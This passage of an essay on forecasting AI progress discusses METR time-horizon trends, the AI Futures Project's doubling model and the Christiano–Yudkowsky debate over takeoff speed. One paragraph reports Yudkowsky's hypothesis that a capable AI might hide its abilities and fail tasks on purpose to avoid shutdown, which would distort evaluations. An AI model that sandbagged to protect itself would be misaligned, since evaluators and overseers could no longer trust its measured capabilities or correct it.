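Some forecasters assume acceleration before it appears in the data. Their main argument is that an AI able to do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. METR considers this a good argument, but it does not establish when the acceleration would begin or how sharp it would be.

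Past data can't settle whether the trend will continue, accelerate or level off. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results up to December 2025. One is a plain exponential, two accelerate and one levels off, and all four fit about equally well. On the curve that levels off, AI systems almost never reach a time horizon of one month. On the other three, they eventually do. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but that shows only that acceleration had not been strong up to then.

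The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model in which this choice matters a great deal. In simplified form, its forecast of the first AI that can automate all of a company's coding has four steps:

1. Take the current time horizon and the time it takes to double.
2. Choose the horizon an automated coder would need. The reanalysis of METR's data uses 125 years of human work, about 250,000 hours, as the project's threshold.
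3. Decide how much harder or easier each doubling will be than the last. The project calls this parameter the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor".
4. Add up the time for all the doublings that remain.

From 12 hours to 250,000 hours is about 14.3 doublings. The table shows when these doublings would be complete if we start from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026 and the first doubling takes 4 months. The dates are illustrative. The project's own forecasts come from a more detailed model that also includes AI's help with research.

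| Each doubling takes | Total time | Threshold reached in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.6 years | 2028 |
| The same time | 4.8 years | 2030 |
| 10% more time | 9.8 years | 2035 |
| 20% more time | 21 years | 2047 |

The project's full model is just as sensitive to this parameter. METR reports that changing it can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value. So the forecast depends mostly on a judgment about acceleration, not on METR's measurements. Even a good estimate might not last, since the Lucas critique applies to a value estimated while people still do most of the research.

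By comparison, errors in the estimate of the current horizon have little effect on the long-range date. If the true horizon were a tenth of the estimate, reaching the target would take 3.3 more doublings, or 13 months at the current pace. In the reanalysis of METR's data, two reasonable definitions of an 80 percent horizon gave values about ten times apart but changed the forecast date for 125-year tasks by only about 0.9 years.

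In the same reanalysis, replacing an even mix of the two accelerating curves with a plain exponential delayed that date by about 1.7 years. That is far less than the 2028 to 2050 range, partly because these curves bend gently. A forecaster who accepts that growth will accelerate still has to estimate how much it will accelerate.

Forecasts that assume a steady trend can also fail quickly. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that language models' time horizon for solving problems without writing out any intermediate reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is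 above the figure predicted for 2028. One missed forecast isn't enough to show that feedback from AI research caused the jump, since a new training method could produce the same result.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on warning signs

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects that when AI begins to speed up progress, the change will be visible in the trend. He set out this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and later debated it with Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the debate.

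Christiano mainly argues that before anyone can build a powerful technology, someone can usually build a slightly worse version. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre AI will already speed up research a little, and companies will use it because it is worth money. He predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. Doubling now takes about 25 years. He still gave roughly a one-in-three chance to a fast transition without that intermediate stage.

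Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly. In a nuclear reactor, there is a "very huge gap" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001, even though the factor has barely changed. He also pointed out that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI systems, which is very little time in evolutionary terms. He suggested that, on the timescale of AI development, mediocre self-improvement might come only a month before great self-improvement.

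But the speed also depends on how long each round takes, as it did with the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. After 100 rounds, a quantity multiplied by 0.999 each round falls to 0.90 times its starting value, and one multiplied by 1.001 rises to 1.11 times. After 1,000 rounds, they reach 0.37 and 2.7 times. In a reactor without delayed neutrons, 1,000 rounds would pass almost at once. If a round of AI research takes six months, 1,000 rounds would take 500 years. So crossing the threshold by a small amount gives plenty of warning. Yudkowsky's scenario requires either a discovery that pushes the feedback far above the threshold or rounds that become very short.

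The step from chimpanzees to people, which Yudkowsky had already used against Hanson, might be an example of such a jump, since only people developed science and technology. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could have large effects once those abilities began to matter. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful, so he said they would already have made any simple change that made the systems ten times better. Yudkowsky accepted part of this but did not think it ruled out a sudden gain in general ability.

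His other objection is that the measures people plot may not show when AI's effects will jump. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, hardly anyone would notice when it went from 5 to 15, but it would transform society when it went from 66 to 200. Similarly, researchers could extend a smooth curve of how well language models predict text, but they could not tell from it when the models would learn to do a particular kind of work. Christiano replied that he would forecast gradual change in useful measures too, such as the money people pay for AI, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a measure that would jump.

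Yudkowsky doubted that economic figures would give a warning, because regulation can keep early AI out of the economy. He also thought that a capable AI might hide its abilities if it expected people to shut it down. Hiding them would also distort test results such as METR's, since an AI that fails tasks on purpose appears to have a shorter time horizon than it really has.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would distinguish their views, because both expected steady progress until shortly before any explosion. They settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by a certain date. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. But the bet mostly tests how fast AI improves at mathematics, and according to Astral Codex Ten, a win should move people only a little towards Yudkowsky's view.

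Events so far support the first half of Christiano's view. AI systems that help with research but can't run it have been in wide use for more than a year, and the available estimates suggest their feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration. The second half, that the trend will show feedback as it strengthens, remains untested. The clearest change in the trend came in 2024, before AI gave researchers much help. Events so far are also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since a large jump in ability may still come.

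### Measurements that could show the change earlier

A forecaster can find out sooner by measuring the causes instead of waiting for the curve to bend. These measurements would help most:

- How fast research teams progress with current AI tools and with tools from a year earlier, in a randomized experiment like the one described for chip makers.
- How people spend their time on a research project done with AI. METR says that turning time horizons into a research speed-up requires records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing work themselves. As in the 100-hour project, further gains depend on whether this human work keeps shrinking.
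- How much capability improves when training compute stays the same. A speed-up that disappears in this comparison came from spending.
- How systems do on a fixed set of long tasks that people have actually completed under timed conditions. This would separate progress from changes in the tests.
- How much AI earns outside research. Christiano has predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will earn at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work. If research sped up that much without such earnings, his expectation of broad, gradual change would look doubtful.

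Randomly assigning tools to teams could detect feedback long before METR's series does. In the example with shrinking doublings, the horizon after one year is only 1.3 times as long as on the plain exponential, but it is already growing 43 percent faster than at the start. If AI's help with research caused all of that acceleration, teams with current tools would progress at least 43 percent faster than teams with tools from the start of the year. An experiment precise enough to detect a 20 percent difference could find the change after about seven months, while the gap between the curves takes about 18 months to exceed a factor of two. Only the AI companies can run this experiment on their own research, but they could publish the ratio of the two speeds without revealing their methods.
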